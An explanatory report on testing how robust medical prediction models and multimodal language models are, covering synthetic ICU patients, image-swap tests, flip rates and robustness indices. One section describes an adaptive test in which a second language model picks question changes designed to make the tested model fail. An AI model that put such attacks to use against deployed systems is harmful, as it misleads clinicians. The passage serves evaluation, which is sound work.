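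Gradient ascent produced the last 12 cases. This method starts with a healthy patient's record, calculates how a small change in each reading would affect the model's error, shifts the readings in the direction that raises the error fastest, and repeats. Because the starting patient survived, raising the error means raising the predicted risk of death. The result is a record of a patient who deteriorates over the 48 hours.

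The table compares three models trained on MIMIC-III. The LSTM is a small neural network that reads the 48 hours of data in order, and the channel-wise LSTM is a larger version that processes each measurement separately before combining them. Logistic regression multiplies each reading by a fixed weight and adds the results. Some of the detail comes from the lead researcher's dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (Pias, 2025).

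| Correct answers on the synthetic cases | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vital sign varied | 37.8% | 22.4% | 37.7% |
| Six vital signs critically high | 22.5% | 40.1% | 0.15% |
| Six vital signs critically low | 68.8% | 98.4% | 12.3% |
| Coma scale varied | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Gradual deterioration | 8 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The study's headline result is that the mortality models missed 66% of the injuries in the synthetic cases, where "injury" means a low coma score. That figure seems to describe the two neural networks, which each got a third of the coma-scale cases right. The third and simplest model, logistic regression, got them all right.

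Some models gave no alert for very slow breathing or low blood glucose. The percentages for single vital signs overstate how well the models detect critical values, because the test sets also include normal values. All three models scored 33.6% on glucose. Pias tested an LSTM of similar design that detected none of the critical glucose cases and still scored 33%, only because it gave no alert for patients with normal glucose. The results for oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, are similar. Each set of tests had 101 cases, for values from 0% to 100%, and both neural networks scored 10.89%, or 11 out of 101. A model that never alerted would get the same score if the only normal values were those from 90% to 100%.

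Logistic regression fails because it gives each reading a fixed weight, so the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as that reading increases. It can't predict high risk at both ends of a range, although very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous. When the researchers raised all six vital signs to critical levels, its predicted risk fell in every case, partly because the model had learned to associate a higher temperature with survival.

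A predicted risk that moves in the right direction can still be too low to trigger an alert. The channel-wise LSTM's predicted risk rose in over 90% of the six-sign cases, but with all six signs critically high it gave the correct answer in only 40%. A tester who checked only the direction of change would have passed the model, even though it would have raised no alarm in most of those critical cases.

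The LSTM's result on gradual deterioration is less informative than it looks. The researchers made these cases using the LSTM's own gradients, and this method moves each patient towards that model's threshold. The eight cases the LSTM detected had average risks of 0.22 or 0.23, against a threshold of 0.22, so a tiny difference in predicted risk decided whether they counted as detected.

Neither a newer type of model nor more balanced training solved the problem. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, responded better than the LSTM to fast breathing and low temperature, but still missed very slow breathing and high temperature. Training on extra synthetic examples of deaths, or giving real deaths more weight, made little difference overall and sometimes made the response worse.

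### What the ordinary test had shown

On ordinary test patients, the LSTM in Pias's dissertation had an AUROC of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, which many readers would take as good results. It detected 58% of deaths, and 40% of its alerts were correct. So the ordinary test had already revealed a weakness, although somebody who looked only at the AUROC would have missed it. (Never alerting would have given an accuracy of about 87%.)

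The ordinary test could not show which patients the model was likely to miss. Most readings in the training data are close to the middle of the range, and the averages for patients who died are similar to those for survivors. Mean glucose, for instance, was 147 mg/dL in patients who died and 141 in survivors. The model responded weakly to low glucose, plausibly because intensive care staff correct it within minutes, so the records contain few patients whose glucose stayed low and who died of it.

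### Whether the extreme patients are realistic

An isolated extreme reading is plausible. Too much morphine can slow a patient's breathing before other signs change much, and too much insulin can make glucose drop suddenly in someone whose other readings look fine. Several of the models missed these dangers.

But the synthetic patients stay in this state for two days with everything else unchanged. The five starting patients all had the maximum coma score of 15, so a test case with a glucose of 20 mg/dL describes someone who is fully awake after 48 hours at a level that would normally cause a coma. The coma-scale cases include every combination of eye, speech and movement scores. Pias and colleagues highlight one failure in which the patient doesn't open their eyes or move at all, even in response to pain, but holds a normal conversation. Each score is valid, but the combination would be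 extremely rare.

Pias and colleagues measured how unusual their cases were using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of values would have to shift to match another. The distance from the training data was 12.4 for ordinary test patients and 33.4 for the synthetic patients with several altered signs. The researchers accept that this difference partly explains the poor results, but argue that the failures are still unacceptable because such patients could turn up in a real hospital.

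The reference labels are a bigger problem. Two doctors assessed 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the researchers labelled the rest from published ranges, counting a sustained critical reading as a death. The doctors often rated the 18 cases very differently from the LSTM. In one case, with a blood pressure of 52/48, a pulse of 21 and an oxygen saturation of 34%, they put the risk of death at 75% and 95%, while the LSTM put it at 8%. Even for the mildest of the 18, in which body temperature gradually dropped, the doctors' average was 35%, well above the threshold. This is strong evidence that the model should have alerted in these cases.

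The automatic labels are less convincing, particularly for high glucose. Pias also grouped real test patients by whether a reading was critically low, normal or critically high. The dissertation's figures for sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value imply that about 23% of patients with critically high glucose died, yet the synthetic test labels every patient with critically high glucose as a death. A 23% risk is barely above the LSTM's threshold of 22%, and a patient whose other readings are all healthy is probably at lower risk than the average patient in that group. In many of the synthetic cases, it may have been correct for the model not to raise an alert.

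The LSTM also did better on real patients with extreme readings than its synthetic results suggest.

| Deaths detected among real patients | Reading normal | Reading critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose, critically high | 55% | 73% |
| Breathing rate, critically high | 54% | 66% |
| Systolic blood pressure, critically low | 61% | 78% |

This is probably because very ill people usually have several abnormal readings at once, which gives the model more information. For critically low glucose, the LSTM detected none of the deaths. However, nearly every measure for that group is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, so the group probably contained only a few patients.

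The cancer tests have similar problems. The breast cancer model gave no alerts at any tumour size, and its average accuracy on the synthetic cases was 48.9%. But the test treated death within five years as the correct prediction even for tumours smaller than 20 mm. Most women with breast tumours that small live much longer, so the model was usually right not to give an alert for them. The test also included tumours up to 986 mm wide, almost a metre.

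Comparing two versions of the same patient can reveal a model's error even when the patient's true risk is unknown. The researchers changed only the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive the cancer cells look, in the records of women who had died. The model gave alerts for 65.8% of them at grade 3 and 63.9% at grade 4, although grade 4 is worse. The difference is small, but it is in the wrong direction. SEER has about 82,000 breast cancer cases at grade 3 and only 3,000 at grade 4, which may be why the model never learned the difference.

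### Passing by overreacting

Pias later tried to fix the mortality models by penalising them during training when their predicted risk strayed from a U-shaped curve, high at both ends of a vital sign's range. On the synthetic glucose test, the share of critical cases the LSTM detected rose from 0% to 94%. On ordinary patients, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and the share of its alerts that were correct fell from 40% to 26%.

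The trade-off can be seen in real patients with critically high glucose, where the retrained model detected every death but also raised an alert for 96% of the survivors. It had learned to treat high glucose as an emergency almost regardless of the rest of the record. Such a model would score very well on a test made only of extreme cases labelled as deaths, but would be close to useless for deciding which of these patients needs help first. A responsiveness test therefore needs to include some patients who have an unusual reading but are not in danger, such as a trained athlete with a resting pulse of 42.

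Another remedy is to handle extreme inputs outside the model. Pias and colleagues suggest applying simple medical rules first, so that obvious emergencies never depend on the model's score, or using a separate detector to flag patients unlike those in the training data. Somebody still has to examine the flagged patients, and a detector that is too strict will flag too many.

### Removing and swapping medical images

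Multimodal models, which take in both text and images, can be given another kind of responsiveness test. If a question depends on an image, removing or replacing that image should change the answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran such tests on multiple-choice questions from the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA* (*The Illusion of Readiness*, 2025).

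The researchers first removed the images from all the questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM set, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA set. This suggests that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone, so a high score without the images is not necessarily a fault. To check whether it was, the team selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20%.

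The swap test replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one showing a disease listed among the wrong options. The text stayed the same, but that disease was now the correct answer.

| Accuracy | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, image removed | 40 questions, original image | 40 questions, swapped image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
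| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Newer models have replaced all five, so these percentages describe 2025 systems. The tests would work on any model that accepts images.

Without the images, four of the models scored well above the 20% expected by chance on the 175 questions. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models picked up on patterns in the options or remembered questions that are available online. Two further tests without the images support this. Shuffling the options reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, and replacing all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions reduced it to 20%. So the original options must have contained clues to the answer. Exam writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble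 the right one, which could be enough of a clue. The shuffling result is weaker evidence because a drop of 5.7 points is only 10 questions. With the images present, GPT-5 got 8 more questions right after shuffling, and there is no obvious reason why shuffling should help.

The swap test is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues conclude that many models rely on learned pairings of images and answers instead of interpreting the image. But a model that ignored the image would keep its original answer, which the swap makes wrong, so it would score close to 0% on the questions it had originally answered correctly. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it must have switched to the new correct answer in many cases.

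A single accuracy figure combines errors that could have different causes. In one published example, the researchers replaced a picture of dermatomyositis, a disease of the skin and muscles, with one of porphyria. GPT-5 still answered dermatomyositis, so it failed to respond to the change. In another, they replaced a scan of a brain malformation with one of an aneurysm, and GPT-5 answered Paget disease, which was neither the old answer nor the new one. Here the model did respond to the change, but it misread the new image.

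The new images may also have been harder. The team found them through Google Image Search and checked each one by hand, and acknowledges that the swap could have changed the difficulty. A useful control would replace each image with another picture of the same disease. If accuracy fell by 30 points there too, the problem would be unfamiliar images rather than a failure to notice that the disease had changed. The sample is also small, with only 40 questions. The percentages correspond to 120 answers, so the researchers probably asked each question three times or used three replacement images for each.

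GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 5 points after the swap, but that does not make it the most responsive model, because it had answered only 36.7% of the original questions correctly and had little accuracy to lose. Gu and colleagues convert the drops in accuracy into a mean robustness score, and a model with low initial accuracy can score better on a measure of this kind.

### Whether refusing to answer is a failure

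GPT-4o's 3.4% on the 175 questions without images, the lowest score in the table, comes mostly from refusals. It typically explained that it couldn't see the image and asked for a description. If it guessed at random when it did answer, its 6 correct answers imply that it answered about 30 questions and declined about 145.

Declining was the correct response to these questions because an essential part of the input was missing. In such cases, a model should reject the input or refer the case to a person. GPT-4o declined even though the prompt told it to reply only with one of the options. The other four models named a disease for many patients despite having almost no information about them, and scored higher as a result. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's refusals may reflect appropriate caution.

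The refusals also seem to have been selective. On the JAMA questions, where the text is usually enough, removing the images lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 69.9% to 68.9%. If it had refused whenever an image was missing, its accuracy would have been close to zero.

The researchers also tried replacing one wrong option with "Unknown", which gave the models a permitted way to decline to answer. Their published examples treat "Unknown" as the correct choice when the image is missing, but their accuracy table still counts the original diagnosis as correct, so a model that chose "Unknown" every time would have scored zero.

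A fairer test would set out in advance which cases call for a refusal, and would count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. It would also include the same questions with their images, because refusing to answer when the image is available is a failure. A model that refuses to interpret a readable scan leaves the doctor with no help, and if this happens often enough, staff will stop using it.

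## How a robustness score is calculated

Testing a model on 1,000 patients under ten perturbations produces 10,000 results. To turn them into one number, the tester has to decide what to compare each altered answer with, which cases to count, which perturbations to include, and how to combine the results. Two testers who decide differently can give the same model very different scores.

### What to compare the altered answer with

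One option is to compare the model's answer on the altered input with its own answer on the original. This gives the flip rate:

flip rate = cases whose decision changes ÷ all cases.

The other is to compare it with the reference label, which gives the accuracy under perturbation:

accuracy under perturbation = cases decided correctly after the change ÷ all cases.

Testers often report how far this is below the original accuracy, either in percentage points or relative to where the model started:

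relative accuracy drop = (original accuracy − accuracy under perturbation) ÷ original accuracy.

Absolute and relative drops can rank models in opposite orders. A model that falls from 90% to 81% loses 9 points, while one that falls from 50% to 42.5% loses 7.5. But the second model has the larger relative drop, at 15% compared with 10%.

A stricter measure gives credit only for patients whom the model never gets wrong:

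share correct under every variant = cases decided correctly on the original and on all altered versions ÷ all cases.

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision about each of 100 patients and gets 90 right. A perturbation turns 8 of the 90 correct decisions into wrong ones and corrects 2 of the 10 mistakes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Plain reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | (8 + 2) ÷ 100 | 10% | One patient in ten gets a different decision |
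| Accuracy under perturbation | (90 − 8 + 2) ÷ 100 | 84% | The model is right about 84 altered patients |
| Relative accuracy drop | (90 − 84) ÷ 90 | 6.7% | The model loses a fifteenth of its accuracy |
| Share correct under every variant | (90 − 8) ÷ 100 | 82% | The model is right about 82 patients both times |

Ten decisions changed, but accuracy fell by only 6 points because 8 of the changes were new mistakes and 2 were corrections. Accuracy can never fall by more than the flip rate, but it can stay almost the same even when the flip rate is high. When there are more than two possible answers, the flip rate also counts switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

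Two models can change about the same share of their answers but lose different amounts of accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested four small language models on 300 items: 100 questions about biomedical research, 100 medical exam questions, and 100 tweets to sort by their attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. The test was then repeated with a false health claim added to each item, along with a warning that evidence did not support the claim. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, or nearly 60 out of 300. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points, from 60% to 54%, while GPT-4.1-Nano's fell by 8, from 66% to 58%.

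Zhao and Yang infer that GPT-4.1-Nano lost more correct answers, while Qwen more often swapped one wrong answer for another. That would produce these figures, but so would Qwen correcting more of its own mistakes. To tell which happened, a reader would need separate counts of right-to-wrong, wrong-to-right and wrong-to-wrong changes. The models also differ by only six items out of 300, which is weak evidence that GPT-4.1-Nano is more fragile.

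A tester who has reference labels should report how often the model's advice changes and how often it becomes wrong, because a hospital will want to know both.

For a model that outputs a risk score, the tester can also compare the scores themselves, without any threshold. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of patients survives a perturbation. The tester ranks the patients by their original scores, ranks them again by their altered scores, and takes the difference d between each patient's two ranks. With n patients and no ties, the correlation is

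ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means the order has reversed. If two neighbours in a list of five patients swap places, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Like the AUROC, rank correlation misses a change that moves every score by the same amount, even if many patients cross the decision threshold.

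### Which cases to count

Testers often leave some cases out of the score, although counting every case in the test set is simplest. Gu and colleagues, for instance, excluded questions whose images set off the models' filters for graphic content, which left 743 of 947 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. This was hard to avoid because a blocked question produces no answer to score, but the excluded images may show some of the worst injuries, so the results may not apply to such cases.

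Another common method counts only the cases that the model originally got right. In the example with 100 patients, this gives a failure rate of 8 out of 90, or 8.9%. This method excludes the two corrected mistakes, so the score doesn't reflect any improvements.

In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) took this approach with 16 language models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model questions from MedQA, a set based on the American medical licensing exam, and kept 100 that it answered correctly. They reasoned that a model that never knew the answer can't show whether its knowledge holds up under pressure.

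This is sensible, but it has two side effects. A model that guesses will get some questions right by luck, and the test includes those questions as if the model could answer them reliably. The models also face different questions, because each has its own set of correct answers. A weak model's set probably contains more easy questions than a strong model's, which makes comparing them less direct.

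### Fixed and adaptive perturbations

A fixed battery applies the same changes to every model. Pan and colleagues instead used an adaptive test, in which a second language model chooses the next change based on the tested model's answers. The test runs for up to five rounds per question and stops as soon as the tested model gets an answer wrong. The second model can use six kinds of change, alone or in certain combinations.

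| Change to the question | Correct answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Add an irrelevant story, such as a diagnosis in a relative or a pet | The same |
| Add sentences that favour a wrong answer, such as a colleague's preference | The same |
| Add several plausible wrong options | The same |
| Replace the correct option with "none of the options are correct" | The replacement option |
| Ask which options are not correct | All the other options |
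| Make a value impossible, such as a temperature of 48 °C | A new option stating that the text contains impossible information |

Three of these changes keep the correct answer and three replace it, so the test combines invariance and responsiveness. Each answer is marked right or wrong against the altered question's answer key.

The median failure rate was 94%. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. A question counted as failed if the model answered it wrongly in any round, so these figures will be higher than the failure rate for a single change. If a model had a 43% chance of failing each round, independently of the other rounds, it would fail at least once in five rounds 94% of the time, since 1 − 0.57⁵ is about 0.94.

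Real rounds aren't independent, and most of the models failed within three rounds. But repeated attempts are probably not the whole explanation. Inverting the question alone produced an average failure rate of 60%. Pan and colleagues also tested six of the better models on open-ended health questions, where each attack rewrote the prompt only once. These models failed 76% of the time on average. Even there, the attacker first picked out something the model had done well and then designed a change to undo it.

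Faulty questions account for some of the failures. Two physicians reviewed 100 altered questions for each of three changes. They judged that 97% of the questions with impossible values were valid, as were 96% of the inverted questions and 86% of those with extra options. Because the test stops at the first wrong answer, one faulty question can end it. These errors are too rare to explain a 94% failure rate, but they could affect a comparison between two models with similar results.

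An adaptive test is good at showing whether somebody can make a model fail, which matters if users will try to. It is a much weaker measure of how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because real patients don't study its previous answers and choose the change most likely to break it. The 94% is therefore not an estimate of the share of patients who would get wrong advice.

### The same patients or different ones

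Suppose a test applies the same four perturbations to the inputs for 100 patients, and each perturbation flips the decision for 5 of them. The average flip rate is 5%, but the number of patients with at least one flipped decision could be 5, if every perturbation affects the same patients, or as high as 20, if each affects a different 5.

| | Same 5 patients each time | Different patients each time |
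| --- | --- | --- |
| Average flip rate | 5% | 5% |
| Patients who flip at least once | 5 | 20 |
| Share correct under every variant, if all 100 were right originally | 95% | 80% |

The two situations need different remedies. If predictions for the same five patients flip under every perturbation, the model's scores for them are probably close to the decision threshold, so a hospital could ask a doctor to review borderline scores. If predictions for 20 patients flip, each under only one perturbation, the model may have several separate weaknesses, such as one with rounded temperatures and another with missing lab values.

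The average can't distinguish these situations, but it does limit how many patients could flip at least once. That number can't be smaller than the number who flip under the worst perturbation or larger than the total number of flips. A tester who has kept the results for each patient can count these patients directly.

### A worked score from RISED

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, define a robustness score for models that run on patient records. RISED is a preprint from May 2026 and not an accepted standard, but it gives explicit formulas and enough results to see how they behave. Its Perturbation Sensitivity Score (PSS) is the average flip rate across the battery:

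PSS = (flip rate under perturbation 1 + … + flip rate under perturbation m) ÷ m.

Here m is the number of perturbations, which are weighted equally. A lower PSS is better, and RISED's default pass mark is below 0.05, or 5%.

The researchers first tried the score on 10,000 computer-generated patients, 30% of whom had a harmful clinical event. They trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on 8,000 patients and tested it on the other 2,000. Its AUROC was 0.961, but this doesn't show that it would predict events well in real patients, because the researchers generated the outcomes from the same features that the model used.

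Two of the battery's four perturbations added random noise, at levels of 5% and 10%, to imitate differences in lab measurements between sites. The other two multiplied every patient's age by 1.05 or 1.06, to imitate a change in units or in how precisely a system records a value. Flip rates ranged from 2.5% for one of the age changes to 10.1% for the stronger noise, and the PSS was 0.064, so the model failed.

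Both age changes had flip rates below 5%, and both noise levels had flip rates above it. The same model would have passed if the battery had contained only the age changes, and would have failed by a wider margin if it had contained only the noise. It would also have passed if the battery had included three further mild perturbations that each flipped 2.5% of patients, because the average would have fallen to about 4.7%.

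Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, calling the PSS "a property of the chosen perturbation battery, not a model invariant". They advise reviewers to evaluate the score and the battery together. They describe the noise as a baseline and recommend that hospitals build their own batteries from changes that happen there, such as a move to new diagnosis codes or from mg/dL to mmol/L.

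The age changes are especially hard to justify, because a change of units would not turn an 80-year-old into an 84-year-old. Age was the model's most important predictor, and 59% of the patients with a harmful event were 75 or older, compared with 28% of all patients. Adding four years could therefore raise a patient's actual risk, so these perturbations may not be label-preserving. The multipliers of 1.05 and 1.06 are also nearly the same, so half of the score comes from two almost identical tests.

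The score does depend on the model too. The researchers ran the same battery on two other models with similar AUROCs.

| Model | AUROC | PSS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 0.961 | 0.064 |
| Logistic regression | 0.963 | 0.027 |
| Random forest, which averages many decision trees | 0.955 | 0.019 |

Because the three models were tested on the same patients with the same perturbations, their scores are fair evidence that XGBoost was the least stable of them under these changes. A hospital could not compare models this way using two scores from different test batteries.

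The PSS of 0.064 also doesn't show how many patients were affected. The decision flipped for at least 202 of the 2,000 patients, because the stronger noise alone flipped that many. If no patient's decision flipped more than once, the total would be about 512. So between 10% and 26% of patients got a different decision under at least one perturbation, even though the average flip rate was 6.4%.

The rank correlation was above 0.95 for every perturbation. Bellibatlu and colleagues take this to mean that the instability is concentrated in patients near the decision threshold. Another of their results suggests that "near" has to include scores more than 0.05 from the threshold. Only 72 patients (3.6%) had an original score within that distance, but 202 flipped under the stronger noise, so at least 130 of those who flipped started further away. A hospital that sent only scores between 0.45 and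 0.55 to a doctor would have missed most of the patients who flipped.

### Averaging five different tests

Gu and colleagues combined less similar results, from five of the tests they ran on medical exam questions with images. For each test, they calculated a fragility between 0 and 1. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average fragility.

Each fragility has its own formula. For shuffled options and swapped images, it is the drop in accuracy divided by 100. For the removal of images from the full question sets, it is the drop averaged over all 1,884 questions. For the 175 questions that depend on the image, it is

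(accuracy without the image − 20) ÷ 80,

or zero if accuracy is below 20%, the level expected from guessing. The formula for replacing wrong options adds three parts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Applying the formulas to the published accuracies gives these results:

| Fragility | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI o3 | OpenAI o4-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images removed, all questions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
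| Images removed, 175 questions that need them | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Options shuffled, no images | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Wrong options replaced | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Images swapped | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0 |
| **Robustness score** | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o has the best score by a wide margin, although it was the least accurate of the five on the original questions. Part of the reason is that the formulas count a refusal as a wrong answer. On the 175 questions that need an image, GPT-4o's refusals kept its accuracy below 20%, so its fragility is zero, the best possible score. But when the researchers removed the images from all the journal questions, its refusals widened the drop in accuracy and made it look more fragile.

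GPT-4o's accuracy rose after the image swap, and the formula counts any rise as zero fragility. Compared with the other four models' averages, this test added about 0.06 to GPT-4o's overall score, while the 175 questions added about 0.04.

A model that always picked option A would get an even higher robustness score. It would answer about 20% of five-option questions correctly with or without images, before and after shuffling, and before and after a swap. Its fragility would be close to zero on every test, and its robustness score would be close to 1. A score based on drops in accuracy should therefore be reported with the original accuracy.

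When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones and left the images in place, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. The formula for replaced options counts this rise as fragility, but a competent doctor would also do better if the wrong options had nothing to do with the picture.

Using an unweighted average is also a choice to treat the five parts as equally important. The image-swap test, with 40 questions, has the same weight as the removal test, with 1,884. The image-swap test accounts for more than a third of the total fragility for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. The average could still be useful for tracking versions of one model if readers can also see the five parts.

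Averages over tasks have the same problem. In the study by Zhao and Yang, Qwen lost 19 points on vaccine tweets and 1 on research questions, and gained 2 on exam questions. Its average loss of 6 points is not close to its result on any of the three tasks.

### A robustness index that alters no inputs

De Jong and colleagues did not alter any images or score any decisions to calculate the Robustness Index for pathology models, which they introduced in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. A pathology foundation model turns each image of tissue into a long list of numbers, and an image's nearest neighbours are the images with the most similar lists. The index compares two counts of these neighbours:

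index = neighbours with the same cancer type ÷ neighbours from the same medical centre.

The researchers count how many of each image's neighbours share its cancer type and how many share its medical centre. They add up each count over all images, then divide the first total by the second. If 30 of every 50 neighbours share the image's cancer type and 25 share its medical centre, the index is 30/25 = 1.2. Virchow2 had an index of 1.2, the highest of the ten models.

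The index can still be relevant to decisions. The researchers also classified each image by the most common cancer type among its neighbours, then checked which neighbours caused the mistakes. With five centres, about 20% of these neighbours should come from the image's own centre by chance, but for the model Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is good evidence that similarity between images from the same centre contributed to the model's errors. A hospital can't get a flip rate from this result, because nobody tested the same tissue with two different stains or scanners.

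The name also covers several calculations. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25 neighbours instead of 50. A later version changed the formula and ranges from 0 to 1. It ignores neighbours that match the image on both cancer type and centre, or on neither, and takes the share of the remaining neighbours that match on cancer type. If 20 of the neighbours in the example match on both, 10 match only on cancer type and 5 only on centre, so the later index is 10/15, or 0.67. The same model therefore scores 1.2 on the original index and 0.67 on the later one, and the point at which biology outweighs the centre moves from 1 to 0.5. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 models, with scores from 0.463 to 0.877.

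*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports that the later version of the index can leave out many images. An image counts only if at least one of the neighbours used in the calculation matches it on exactly one of the two features. On Camelyon, a dataset of tumour and normal tissue, the calculation used each image's 11 closest neighbours, but the first such neighbour was typically about the 149th closest. As a result, only 10% to 46% of images counted, depending on the model, and each model's index was based on a different part of the dataset.

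Grisi and colleagues propose a measure that gives every image its own result. For each image, it finds the five nearest neighbours that share only the biology and the five nearest that share only the centre, then compares their average distances. Both measures ranked models in nearly the same order on Camelyon, with a rank correlation of 0.95. So the missing images seem to matter less for ranking models than for interpreting a particular value.

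Comparing index values from different versions can be badly misleading. In the original study, Virchow2 had an index of 1.2 and Phikon had 0.84. When Grisi and colleagues applied the later version to Camelyon, Virchow2 had 0.81 and Phikon had 0.009. Virchow2 was well ahead both times, but comparing its 0.81 on Camelyon with Phikon's 0.84 in the original study would make Phikon seem slightly more robust.

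## Where the target for a score comes from

A robustness score can pass or fail only if someone has set a target for it to reach. Developers can adopt a round number by convention. They can also base the target on the performance of clinicians or of the model being replaced. Or they can decide how much harm is tolerable and calculate how many changed decisions would cause it.

### A conventional 5%

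RISED's pass mark, an average flip rate (PSS) below 0.05, is a convention. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose it because 5% is a common tolerance for decision errors when researchers validate clinical prediction models. They describe it as a starting value, not a derived constant, and advise users to recalibrate it for each use. They add that calibrating it against models already deployed requires more data from hospital records, since most of their real data came from national health surveys.

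The borrowed figure also doesn't apply directly to changed decisions, because it is a tolerance for wrong decisions, and some changes correct a mistake.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A test on 2,000 patients only estimates the score, and another 2,000 patients would give a slightly different result. RISED therefore calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The software draws 2,000 patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this 1,000 times and takes roughly the middle 95% of the results, with a correction for bias and skew.

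The model passes if the whole interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the limit falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more patients.

The XGBoost model that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested on computer-generated patients had a PSS of 0.064, with an interval from 0.058 to 0.070, so it failed. The researchers then ran a threshold sweep, applying the same rule with different limits. The model failed at every limit they tried from 0.025 to 0.05 and passed at 0.075 and 0.10. A limit of 0.06 or 0.065 would have made the result inconclusive, but they didn't test any limits in that range.

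They reported a sweep only for that model, but they also published intervals for models trained on six real datasets. Applying their rule at three limits gives these verdicts:

| Dataset | Patients tested | PSS (95% interval) | Limit 0.025 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.075 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer-generated patients | 2,000 | 0.064 (0.058–0.070) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Heart disease, 1989 | 61 | 0.078 (0.041–0.123) | Fail | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
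| Heart disease, 2024 telephone survey | 8,978 | 0.036 (0.033–0.039) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Diabetes, 2021–2023 examination survey | 820 | 0.027 (0.020–0.033) | Inconclusive | Pass | Pass |
| Diabetes, 2023 survey | 5,423 | 0.017 (0.014–0.019) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Heart disease, 2024 national survey | 1,950 | 0.011 (0.008–0.015) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hospital patients with diabetes, 1999–2008 | 19,899 | 0.0004 (0.0002–0.0006) | Pass | Pass | Pass |

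Five of the seven models pass at a limit of 0.05, but only three would pass at 0.025. Whether two of the models pass therefore depends on the limit, and the reason for choosing 0.05 over 0.025 is weak.

The interval rule is sensible. The 1989 heart disease test has only 61 patients, too few to settle whether the model meets the limit, but a rule based only on the score of 0.078 would have failed the model anyway. The interval rule can still pass a model on too little evidence. If none of the 61 patients had flipped, every random draw would also have contained no flips, and the model would have passed.

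The interval also accounts only for chance in which patients were in the test, not for the choice of perturbations, which can matter more. Adding three mild perturbations to the battery would have moved the XGBoost model's score by more than the width of the interval.

The decision threshold also affects the score. The model that predicts readmission for hospital patients with diabetes has a PSS of 0.0004, which is 125 times below the limit, although its AUROC of 0.636 is the lowest of the seven. Its PSS is probably so low because readmission was uncommon, so hardly any patients had a score near 0.5, the threshold the researchers appear to have used. They also found that moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 could change the decision for 49% of patients, which suggests that about half of the scores were between 0.1 and 0.5. A hospital that used a threshold closer to 0.1, as it might for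 an uncommon event, could get a much higher flip rate from the same model and perturbations.

### A 5% drop in F1

RISED fixes the perturbations and limits how many decisions may change. In *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), the tester instead sets an acceptable loss of performance and finds the largest perturbation that keeps the loss within that limit. The tester adds noise to one input at a time, increases it step by step, and recalculates the model's performance at each level.

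The example of an acceptable loss in TRIAGE is a drop of less than 5% in F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × true alerts ÷ (2 × true alerts + false alerts + missed cases).

The invented sepsis alarm, with 160 true alerts, 500 false alerts and 40 missed cases, has an F1 of 320/860, or 0.372.

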